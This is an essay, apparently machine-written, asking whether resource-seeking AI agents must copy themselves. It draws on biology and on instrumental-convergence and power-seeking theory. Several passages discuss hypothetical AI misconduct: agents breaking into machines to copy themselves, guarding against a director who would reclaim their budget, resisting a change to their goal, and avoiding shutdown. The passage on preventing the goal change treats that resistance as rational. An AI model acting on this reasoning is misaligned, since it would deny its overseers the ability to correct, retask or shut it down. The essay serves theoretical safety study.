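# Do artificial agents that seek resources need to copy themselves?

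## The question and the terms it turns on

An artificial agent is an AI system that has goals and beliefs about the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. This is close to the rough definition in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Since the late 2000s, some writers on AI safety have argued that almost any such agent will try to gain money, computing power and energy, because these help with almost any goal. Plants and animals both gather resources and reproduce, and natural selection ties the two together. It is much less clear that they have to go together in an artificial agent. Such an agent might gather resources without ever copying itself and still affect the world for centuries through a fund, an institution or a habit that people have picked up.

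### An agent with an archive to keep

Suppose a library gives an artificial agent a collection of digital records and instructs it only to keep them readable for 200 years. The instruction doesn't mention money or power, but disks wear out, file formats fall out of use, and somebody has to pay for electricity, so the agent needs an income. It needs storage in more than one place so that a flood doesn't end the project. It also needs protection against thieves, and perhaps against a future library director who wants to reclaim the budget.

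It could do this in several ways, only one of which clearly involves making more of the same agent. It could keep running, charge for access and save the surplus. It could start copies of itself on other machines, with the same instruction, so that the loss of one matters less. It could put its money into a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose, and leave the trustees to hire whatever help they need a century from now. It could try to establish a custom, such as having every new group of archivists recopy the oldest tenth of the collection, which people then keep up because their predecessors did. Or it could help design a successor, which need not resemble it, and hand over the work.

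### Goals, drives, resources and influence

Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed, relative to a measure of success, to the extent that one can predict its decisions well by supposing that it optimises that measure. A mouse that wanders a maze at random scores lowest, and one that takes the single best route to the cheese scores highest. Rajcic and Søgaard think no such score is objective. Without the cheese, wandering looks the same as searching. Even with the cheese in place, it is hard to say whether the mouse is after this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. They also ask whether a legal right to the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it.

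These doubts count against attempts to measure goal-directedness, but the definition is good enough for the conditional question of whether a goal-directed agent must copy itself. The puzzle about what exactly the mouse wants also applies to the archive. An agent whose goal is for the records to be readable in 200 years can retire once a well-run trust has taken over, but not if its goal is to keep them readable itself, because no trust can do that for it. Agents with these two goals might behave identically for the first decade. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related safety point that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, since a system may behave helpfully because doing so serves some other objective.

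An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue something because it helps with many different goals, not because the agent values it for itself. This use of "drive" comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who applies it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) to tendencies that will be present in an advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the word suggests an inner tug which willpower may or may not resist. He notes that nobody says people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing them prevents trouble that would interfere with most of their aims. The tax return seems a better comparison for the archive agent than an inner tug, because the agent would pay its storage bill for much the same reason.

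Resource acquisition means gaining control of money, computing power, energy, materials or access that an agent can use to pursue its goal. Computing power is especially important because an artificial agent cannot run without it, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs*, a legal article about telling AI agents apart.

Persistence of influence is the continued effect of an agent's goal on the world, whether or not the agent or any copy of it still exists. If the library switches the archive agent off in year 12 and the trust still pays for new disks in year 150, the agent's influence has outlasted it. Bostrom comes close to this idea when he argues that software able to switch bodies or copy itself exactly need not care much about surviving as a particular physical object, and that continuity of goals matters more. The archive case goes further, because if the agent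 etched the whole collection into a material that lasts 200 years, it could shut down immediately and nobody would have to keep pursuing its goal.

### Weights and instances

Training a present-day AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are stored like any other file. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and runs them. Each run is called an instance, and many instances of one model can run at once. Whoever controls the hardware can therefore make another running copy without retraining the model, paying only for the computing time.

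An instance of a model is harder to define than an individual animal. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation. Successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several conversations in parallel, so the two don't match one to one. The number of instances can also be large. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite an OpenAI announcement that roughly 10,000 agents, running simultaneously, had worked on one mathematical problem and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

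All this makes copying easy for the owner of the machines, who is not usually the agent. The archive agent would have to rent machines, persuade the library to provide them, or break into someone else's. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) predicts that even a chess-playing robot will try to break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers take great care. In each case the agent needs resources before it can make copies, but this does not show that it needs copies to get resources.

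### Copying the agent and copying information

Self-propagation, in the narrow sense, means that an agent makes further running agents that share its design and its goals, or causes them to be made. Agents can share a design without sharing goals. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI agent's objectives to its training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's requests and the memories it has accumulated. If someone uses the archive agent's model to plan dinners, that instance has the same weights but no goal involving the archive. A stored copy of the weights does not count either, until someone starts it up with the archive agent's instruction. Moving to a new machine when the old one fails also does not count, provided that only one agent runs afterwards.

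Counting agents is harder when copies work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the house then contains one agent or eighteen. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating instances that share a past and then branch as separate, since they can later behave independently. This seems the right way to count for the archive, because the agent would start copies in different places so that they are not all lost together, and a copy that can keep running without the others can also go wrong on its own.

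The broad sense covers copying any information that carries the agent's purpose forward. The usual starting point is the biologist Richard Dawkins's definition of a replicator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are the standard case, and Dawkins added memes, his name for units of culture that people pass on by imitation. The definition even covers a sheet of paper on a photocopier. By that standard, a trust deed with a duplicate in the lawyer's safe has propagated, and so has a page of instructions for archivists.

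The archive agent has to copy the records before each disk fails. If "copying" includes this, the answer to the question is yes, but not very interesting. The instruction leaves open whether the agent also has to make copies of itself.

The same encyclopedia entry describes a stricter test than Dawkins's, proposed by Sterelny, Smith and Dickison, in which each copy must produce another. A custom that each generation of archivists learns from the last could pass this test, but a deed in a drawer does not. Of the options that don't copy the agent itself, the custom is therefore the closest to reproduction.

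| What the archive agent does | Are there more running agents of its kind? | What carries the purpose on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running and saves | No | The agent and its savings |
| Copies itself | Yes | The copies |
| Founds a trust | No | A deed, an endowment and trustees |
| Establishes a custom | No, though people copy the custom from one another | Habit and expectation among archivists |
| Helps to build a successor | Only if the successor shares its design and goal | The later system |

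### Three readings of "require"

Even once "copying" is defined, the claim that seeking resources *requires* self-propagation is ambiguous. It can be about where the drive for resources comes from, how an agent can exert lasting influence, or what happens when many agents compete.

Must an agent descend from reproducers in order to seek resources? In animals, the drive to seek resources evolved by natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs. An appetite for prey presumably spread among the ancestors of wolves in the same way.

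The archive agent has no such ancestors, but it still needs money to buy disks. Bostrom writes that an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, would quite likely care about food, injury and its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. If he and Omohundro are right that a goal alone can give an agent reason to gather resources, the answer on this reading is no. Tarsney, who takes recent objections to the argument seriously, finds at least an element of truth in it but doubts that it lets anyone predict much.

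Bostrom also notes that a digital mind made directly from a human brain might inherit human motives. Its drive to acquire resources would then come indirectly from organisms that reproduce. Something similar may be true, to a lesser degree, of models trained on human writing. Descent from reproducers would then be one possible source of the drive, but that wouldn't make it a requirement.

**Means.** In this sense, the question is whether a single agent must copy itself to have lasting influence, given the other options open to it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes replication as one way for a system to protect itself against destruction, and the creation of "proxy agents" that promote its aims as another. Both spread the risk, so the loss of any one copy or proxy matters less. The claim that replication is one means of self-protection is weaker than the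 prediction about the chess robot, and easier to defend.

Whether the archive agent needs to copy itself depends on what other options it has. If courts reliably enforce trusts and the trust's money lasts, it can do without copies. If no country allowed a machine to put money into a trust, nobody was building a suitable successor, and archivists ignored its customs, copying might be the only option, because a single machine is unlikely to last 200 years undisturbed.

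The **outcome** question is whether the agents that end up holding the most will be those that copy themselves. It concerns a whole population, and the answer doesn't depend on any agent having an opinion about it. Suppose ten libraries each have an archive agent. Nine of the agents save money, set up trusts and keep running without ever copying themselves. The tenth starts one copy of itself every twenty years, and each copy does the same. If there is enough money and hardware, its line doubles ten times in 200 years and reaches 1,024 agents, compared with nine others. Nearly all the archive agents then running would belong to the tenth agent's line, even if all ten archives were in perfect order.

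However, having more copies does not mean holding more resources. If the thousand copies divide a single library's budget between them, each has little, and one old agent with a large endowment may hold more than all of them combined. The copying line ends up holding the most only if its copies bring in resources of their own. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests how that could happen. He argues that an agent that hoards everything may not survive competition, and that it could do better by giving up some of its resources to create other powerful agents that all assist one another. These would not necessarily be clones, he adds, because a rival might find a weakness that all the clones share. So an agent could spread without self-propagation in the narrow sense.

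The outcome is also the same no matter who does the copying. If libraries like the tenth agent's work and keep ordering more instances of it, its line grows as a popular dog breed does, even though the agent never tried to spread.

The answers can therefore differ for the same agent. The archive agent could seek money without descending from anything that reproduced, and could secure its records through a trust without copying itself, even if agents that do copy themselves owned most of the storage. In a country that forbids such trusts, copying itself might be the agent's only way to protect the archive, while most of the wealth stayed with one old agent that got its endowment before the ban and had never copied itself.

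## Why living things tie gathering resources to reproduction

A wolf that catches more than it needs to stay alive can use the surplus to grow, maintain its body, or feed pups. Life-history theory, a branch of biology, studies how organisms divide what they gather among these uses. As *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* explains, the theory assumes that each organism has a finite supply of energy, so energy used for one purpose is unavailable for the others. Biologists expect the division that leaves the most descendants to become common.

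Researchers have measured many of these trade-offs. *Past energy allocation overwhelms current energy stresses in determining energy allocation trade‐offs* cites studies that found trade-offs between growth and reproduction in kangaroos and mice, and between survival and reproduction in lizards and trees. In leatherback turtles, current breeding reduces future breeding.

None of this yet explains why so much of the surplus ends up in offspring and so little in a very long life.

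### Survival plus surviving offspring

A lineage's yearly growth factor tells us how many times larger the lineage is after a year. *Life history strategies*, a teaching page on theoretical ecology, gives a formula for it:

growth factor = adult survival + (births per adult × newborn survival)

The first term is the chance that an adult lives through the year. The second is the average number of offspring it adds that also live through the year. (For species with two sexes, it is simplest to count only females.)

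Suppose one animal never dies and never breeds. Its yearly growth factor, which is its chance of surviving plus its number of surviving offspring, is 1 + 0 = 1, so after a century there is still one animal. A second animal has a 50% chance of surviving each year but adds an average of 0.6 surviving offspring, so its growth factor is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If nothing limits the second animal's line, it multiplies about 13,800-fold in 100 years, even though only about one in a million of its members reaches the age of 20.

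How quickly an organism reproduces matters, as well as how many offspring it has. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41. After ten days, one founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 32.

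Staying alive is worth a good deal, though a 1954 comparison by the ecologist Lamont Cole seemed to suggest otherwise. Cole compared annual plants, which breed once and die, with perennials, which survive to breed again. *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result* (Gleeson, 1987) quotes his conclusion that an annual would gain no more from becoming perennial than from adding one individual to its average litter. Producing one extra seed seems much easier than surviving a winter, so it was puzzling that perennials existed at all.

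Cole's model left out deaths, which Charnov and Schaffer later added. In their version, as given in teaching notes from Brown University, an annual needs 90 extra seeds to match a perennial if one seed in a hundred survives its first year and nine adults in ten survive each later year. Adult survival also protects a species against bad years. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, a review of species that breed only once, describes an earlier model in which a bad year kills all the young. The species is then likely to go extinct if its adults have already died, but surviving adults can breed again.

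A long life can be an excellent way to keep a lineage going, but survival alone can't make the lineage grow, because it can't raise the growth factor above 1.

### When the room runs out

No breeding line can grow by 10% a year forever. If it starts with one animal in a habitat with room for 10,000, it fills the habitat in about 97 years. Its growth factor then has to fall to 1, usually because crowded animals have fewer young or lose more of them. In a population of constant size, each individual leaves, on average, one surviving offspring in its lifetime (*The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*). In the example, yearly survival stays at 0.5, while the number of surviving offspring per animal each year drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

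The immortal non-breeder now holds one place in 10,000, and its share has stopped shrinking and will stay the same as long as no rival can push it out. If crowding gives it even a 1% chance of dying each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving another century, and when it dies a rival's offspring takes its place.

Crowding can also make survival more valuable. Suppose a mutant in the full habitat survives each year with probability 0.9 and has as many surviving offspring as its neighbours. Its growth factor is 1.4, so its descendants spread until crowding reduces each adult's surviving offspring to 0.1 a year. *Density Dependence Triggers Runaway Selection of Reduced Senescence* models a similar situation, in which crowding affects births and the young but not the death rate of adults, and finds that selection for slower ageing can keep reinforcing itself. A full habitat can therefore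 end up with long-lived animals that rarely manage to raise young, though they still have to raise enough to replace the ones that die.

The comparison changes much more if the non-breeder's own holdings grow. Suppose each rival holds one unit of resources, and the immortal animal starts with one unit and increases its holdings by 10% a year. After 100 years without limits on growth, it holds about 13,800 units, exactly as much as the whole rival line. At 11% a year, it would hold about two and a half times as much as the rivals combined. If the world contains only 10,000 units and both sides grow at 10%, they reach the limit after about 89 years, with half each.

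Control of resources depends on how fast the breeder's and the non-breeder's holdings grow and how likely each is to lose them. This is true even though a biologist who measured fitness in descendants would give the non-breeder a zero. Reproduction is one way to increase holdings, and it looks like the only way because animals are so bad at accumulating resources without it.

### Why bodies are poor places to keep a surplus

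A 40-kilogram wolf that grew 10% heavier every year would weigh about 550 tonnes after a century, several times as much as a blue whale, but it would collapse under its own weight long before then. When an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, it weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones have only four times the cross-sectional area. An animal also has to find and carry its food, and it can defend only as much ground as it can patrol. Food stored outside the body rots, or other animals eat it.

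Ageing also limits how long an animal can use the resources it gathers. Maintaining a body takes a lot of energy and is never perfect. Most wild animals die of something else before they are old, so a trait that improves life in old age benefits very few of its carriers. Even an animal that didn't age could die in an accident. With a 5% risk of death each year, half of such animals would die within 14 years, and scavengers would eat the fat they had stored.

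Offspring avoid much of this. They start small, when food can still produce a lot of growth, their bodies are new, and they can move away so that a single fire or predator doesn't kill them all. In many species, even growth is preparation for having offspring. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* describes simple models in which a plant turns surplus energy into either growth or offspring at a constant rate. In these models, the plant does best if it grows without breeding, then puts everything into a single burst of reproduction and dies.

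All these limits come from having a body, so they don't apply to the archive agent's savings. Whether money has comparable limits is a question for economics. In living things, though, resources and reproduction are less closely tied than the arithmetic so far suggests.

### Ants, aspens and small families

Most worker ants never have offspring. They collect food anyway, and much of it goes to the queen's brood.

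The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how helping relatives can evolve. A gene for such help can become more common through the relatives who receive it, because they are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule is that the gene spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. For full siblings in most animals, r is one half. Giving up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more therefore satisfies the rule, since half of three is more than one.

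For a worker that raises its mother's young, one can compare the young directly. In most animals a full sibling is as closely related to the worker as its own child would be, so helping pays if the worker can raise more siblings in the nest than it could raise children on its own. (Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual way of determining sex, which gives full sisters a relatedness of three quarters and a sister and brother one quarter. If the queen raises equal numbers of each, the average is again one half.)

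Worker ants can spend their lives gathering resources without reproducing, but they aren't evidence that foraging could have evolved without reproduction, because their queen reproduces for the colony. If she stopped laying eggs, her workers could keep foraging until they died, but no new workers would replace them.

Quaking aspens are a harder case. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) discusses them at length, starting from an account by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard. An aspen can reproduce by seed, but it can also send up new trunks from its spreading roots, so what looks like a forest may be one enormous plant. Bouchard says that the largest grove covers over 100 acres and that groves can survive for thousands of years. The shared roots feed the trunks at the edge, which helps the grove take over ground before other species can. The grove seems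 to have put its surplus into getting bigger, which a wolf could not keep doing.

The aspen grove may instead have reproduced thousands of times, if each new trunk counts as offspring. Each trunk grows from an earlier one and can differ from it slightly, and the more successful trunks produce more trunks. Papale thinks this is reproduction for the purpose of explaining evolution, whatever we call the grove as a whole, and he cites a similar argument by Godfrey-Smith about strawberry plants. The household assistant with its seventeen copies raised the same problem of whether to count one individual or many. The aspen shows that a lineage can hold a large territory for a very long time without producing separate, genetically new individuals. It is weaker evidence that growth doesn't require copying, because the grove grows by making more trunks.

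People in rich countries also separate resources from reproduction by having fewer children than they could afford. Liu and Lummaa (2013) trace the evolutionary debate about this to a 1986 challenge by Vining, who observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children, although a sociobiologist might have expected them to.

One possible answer is that having fewer children can lead to more descendants in later generations. Parents with two well-educated, wealthy children might have more great-grandchildren than parents with six poor ones. Another, proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children, and they still strive for them although the connection has weakened. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested these ideas on four generations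 of Swedish families in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*.

The researchers started with all live births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They excluded people they couldn't trace and those who emigrated permanently, which left 13,672. Hospital records and the 1930 census showed the size of the family each person came from and the household's social position. The researchers then used Swedish registers to follow the descendants to the end of 2009, comparing their school marks, university attendance and income, and how many survived to 16, married and had children.

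People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. A high social position helped more than a small family did, and a small family helped most in households that already had a high social position. Most of these advantages persisted in weaker form among the grandchildren of the people born in Uppsala. Family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education in the Uppsala generation and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

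Having small families didn't give people more descendants in the long run. Goodman and colleagues estimated each Uppsala-born person's long-term fitness by adding up how many more children each of their living descendants could expect to have, weighted by relatedness, so that a child counted for a half and a grandchild for a quarter. This score rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, up to the largest families. If moderate restraint paid off in the long run, the score would have peaked at a middling number of children. The average person in the Uppsala generation had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised the score.

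This counts against the idea that small families are a long-term reproductive strategy. It fits Kaplan's proposal better but doesn't prove it. The researchers adjusted for factors such as birth weight and the mother's age, but family size was not randomly assigned. They also studied only people born around one Swedish city, in a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and they suspect that the economic effects of family size may be larger elsewhere.

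The study found that people from high-status households in the Uppsala generation had more children than others, mainly because low-status men were more often childless. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2023) similarly finds that among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those who accumulated more income had more children. For women, the relationship changed from negative to positive across the same birth years. N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility* speculates that a positive link between income and number of children will appear in more and more countries this century.

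Vining's puzzle may therefore be temporary. The narrower Uppsala result is that having fewer children made descendants richer but not more numerous. If Kaplan is right about the cause, a drive for resources that evolved because it helped people reproduce can persist after it stops helping them do so. Even then, people would have the drive because their ancestors reproduced.

### Can things evolve just by lasting?

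All these cases have reproduction somewhere in their history. Some philosophers and biologists think natural selection can also work on things that never reproduce. If so, a tendency to gather and keep resources might become common simply because things that had it lasted longer.

Explanations usually start with three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, took from Darwin. Individuals in a population must differ, those differences must affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin points out that natural selection doesn't require competition for scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo it if one divides faster. He concludes that anything with variation, reproduction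 and heritability may evolve, including molecules, populations and species.

Godfrey-Smith tests such lists of conditions for natural selection on a case he calls "Culling". A population contains types A and B, and no individuals reproduce. B individuals die faster because they are worse at fighting off disease, so A's share of the population grows. Under Lewontin's later list, which is based on numbers of offspring, this is not natural selection. His 1970 list mentions survival and is harder to apply. The two types differ in survival, but there are no offspring to resemble their parents.

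Culling can change a population drastically. Suppose individuals of type A survive each step with probability 0.99 and those of type B with probability 0.90. After 100 steps, a population that began with a million of each would have about 366,000 As and 27 Bs. Someone who saw the population then might well think its members had been designed to be durable.

Bouchard thinks differences in persistence like these are enough for natural selection. In his view, reproduction is one of several ways for a lineage to last, and an aspen grove that survives for thousands of years lasts in another way. The biochemist Ford Doolittle applies this idea to the Gaia hypothesis, which says that life on Earth helps keep the planet fit for life. Traditional Darwinists think natural selection for such a tendency is impossible, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. In *Making Evolutionary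 Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle replies that one can treat all life on Earth as a single individual and count lasting longer, as well as reproducing more, as an outcome of selection.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish this selection by survival from what they call sequential selection, in which a system that ruins its own surroundings collapses and reorganises, perhaps many times, until it reaches an arrangement that lasts. Sequential selection requires only one system, provided it gets several attempts.

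Godfrey-Smith doubts that pure culling should count as natural selection. He thinks it is largely right to say that culling is part of natural selection but not enough on its own, though he sees no point in arguing about the smallest part of the process that deserves the name. Typical cases include reproduction and run over many generations. Papale takes a more substantial reason for doubt from Godfrey-Smith's later work. Selection can explain how common a trait is in a population, or it can help explain how the trait came to exist. Culling can explain how common a trait is quite well, but it explains very little about the trait's origin, because the population usually dies out before its members have accumulated many improvements.

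As a rough illustration, suppose a complicated organ needs two changes, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an individual at each step. Without reproduction, an individual with the first change has to survive until it also gets the second. With a survival rate of 0.99 per step, it lasts about 100 steps, so its chance of getting the second change is about one in 10,000. If it can reproduce and pass the first change on, its line may grow to a million members, and then on average one of them gets the second change every step. An eye or a sense of smell needs far more than two changes, and each additional change increases the advantage of reproduction. Sorting without reproduction also shrinks the population. After 1,000 steps, only about 43 of the million durable As would be left, and sorting would not have made any of them more durable.

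This objection applies only partly to the biosphere, because the biosphere can change while it persists. But it changes largely through the evolution of the reproducing organisms in it.

There is also some reason to think that a population whose members only survive could evolve reproduction. Bourrat's *From survivors to replicators* uses simple computer models to argue that natural selection acting on persistence can begin without reproduction or heredity and eventually produce both. In Papale's summary, a mutation first lets one individual produce offspring that can't reproduce, which doesn't save the population from extinction. The population keeps up its numbers and starts to accumulate adaptations only when the offspring can also reproduce. This scenario needs a large population and enough mutations.

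Papale accepts that survival differences can count as a minimal form of natural selection, so long as the population retains their effects in some way. He argues that selection that builds adaptations also requires what he calls regeneration, meaning that new individuals keep replacing those that disappear. These new individuals needn't have parents in the ordinary sense. His example is a model of holobionts, which are animals or plants together with the microbes that live in them. After each round, hosts and microbes go into separate pools, and new holobionts form by drawing at random from both. Holobionts with helpful microbes contribute more to the pools, so helpful microbes become more common, although no new holobiont has a single identifiable parent.

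If Papale is right, complex adaptations need a supply of new individuals that reflects what worked before, and in nature that supply usually comes from reproduction. A car manufacturer can also provide it by dropping the models that break down and combining the best parts of the others in next year's design, so the cars improve without reproducing.

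## How a goal alone can lead an agent to seek resources

The archive agent would start looking for money once it had worked out what 200 years of disks would cost. Omohundro and Bostrom each developed this kind of observation into a general argument about capable agents. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the conclusion that agents with very different final goals (things they pursue for their own sake) have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including resources. If the argument works, an agent can have a drive to seek resources without an evolutionary history. One of the premises could still depend on reproduction, though, so each needs to be checked.

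### Looking for reproduction in the premises

Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a goal and does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Every action, including every calculation, takes space, time, matter and energy.
3. Having more of these would help with almost any goal.
4. Therefore the agent will try to get more of them, unless something counteracts the tendency.

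None of this involves ancestors, offspring or copies. The third premise is the easiest to attack because it has exceptions, though the word "almost" allows for them. For example, an agent whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible has little use for a power station.

Bostrom also explains why the search for resources might never stop. He says that mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into nearly anything useful, such as faster computers, backup systems and defences, and that getting more would take less and less effort. An agent that weighs effort against benefit would then carry on even if each addition helped only slightly. His extreme case is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has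 a reason to stop.

This version does involve reproduction. Bostrom expects the resources needed for expansion to fall so far because of von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. One successful launch could be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe. But the agent can rely on the probes reproducing without copying itself, just as a farmer relies on wheat reproducing. The probes need not share the agent's design or its goal. Without them, each extra ship would take about as many resources as the last and the agent might stop sooner, but it would have the same reason to gather its first resources.

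Bostrom also argues that extra resources have many uses unrelated to social rank, so a machine with no social rivals could still want more computing power than it needs to run. He is answering an objection based on human motives, since people often accumulate wealth to gain status, mates and friends. He does allow that agents that can expand only by using a lot of resources may find expansion a poor investment, and that an agent that arrives late may find that competitors already hold everything. The first case applies to the archive agent, which might well stop at a sound endowment and three storage sites, because a fourth site would cost real money and make little difference.

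### Keeping the goal alive

Suppose the library's director announces on Monday that from Friday the archive agent will plan staff dinners instead. The agent would then stop recopying disks, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. This is goal preservation, which Bostrom considers in a sense more fundamental than survival.

The archive agent loses nothing if an unrelated program takes over the archive, as long as that program does the work. This differs from the case of a wolf, whose genes gain nothing when an unrelated wolf takes over its territory. Bostrom imagines programs that swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

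He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. A trading partner might refuse a deal unless it could see that the agent valued keeping promises for its own sake, so the agent might adopt that goal. The agent might also delete part of a goal that took a lot of resources to store and almost never affected its decisions.

Some philosophers doubt that rationality gives an agent any general reason to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is plausible for an agent that changes its own mind, but less convincing for the archive agent, which gets four days' warning that someone else will change its goal. During those days it still has the old goal, and preventing the change is a way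 to achieve it.

### One outcome or three

The claim that resources help with "almost any goal" is vague. Researchers have tried to make it precise by asking what an agent would do if its goal were chosen at random.

An agent comes to a fork where the left path leads only to outcome A and the right path leads to a choice between B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat all 24 rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. A comes first in six of them, so the agent goes left in a quarter of the rankings and right in the other three quarters.

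The agent goes right because its favourite outcome is usually there, so it doesn't have to enjoy having options. If the value it places on each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the left path is worth 1/2 on average and the right path 3/4, which is the average of the largest of three such numbers.

The agent's chance of going right depends on how one counts outcomes. If B, C and D are the same seaside hotel in May, June and July, an agent that dislikes one will probably dislike all three, so its chance of going right falls towards one half. Having options makes a bigger difference when the options are unlike one another. Money provides such varied options, since the same thousand pounds could pay for disks, a lawyer or a boat.

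### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this kind of example. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

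They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from this state − reward for being here now)

The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front turns the total reward that remains into something like an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

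The central proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the left path best in the example, exchanging the rewards of A and B produces one that makes the right path best. Every reward function of the first kind therefore has a partner of the second kind, but some of the second kind, such as those that rank C first, have no partner. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a similar result holds whenever the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. Going towards the larger set is then optimal for at least half of the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

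Models often represent being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave. If an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, shutdown gives it just one place to end up, while staying on usually allows many others. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay on. For example, suppose we keep the maze and ghosts of the video game Pac-Man but drop its scoring. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the best policy still avoids being eaten immediately.

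The model contains a single agent that doesn't reproduce, and the agent's preference for staying active and keeping options open comes from the layout of the environment. This is good evidence that such a preference doesn't require natural selection.

Turner and colleagues' work is weaker evidence about money. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from other agents. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything that matters. Designers also don't choose rewards at random. The library chose the archive agent's goal with some care, although Turner and colleagues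 warn that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### When more power is clearly more

Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, with some chance events along the way, and cares about the final outcome. He measures its power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each outcome. An observer knows almost nothing about the goal of his "random agent". To the observer, every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and any set of preferences is possible except indifference to everything.

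If one path offers every lottery that a second path offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. If the first path also lets the agent do better whatever it wants, a random agent will almost certainly take it, even at some small risk of a bad result. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits that treating them as useful for every purpose is an idealisation.

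In most real choices, each path closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can cover all such cases and still predict what a random agent will probably do. His proof uses two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, one path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other path lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

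| The agent's attitude | Chance of an acceptable outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose an agent that manages an archive can take a path that rules out total loss or one that raises the chance of keeping every page readable. It would take the first if it would accept anything short of total loss, and the second if it counted any unreadable page as failure. We therefore can't say which path gives the agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, without knowing which outcomes it would accept.

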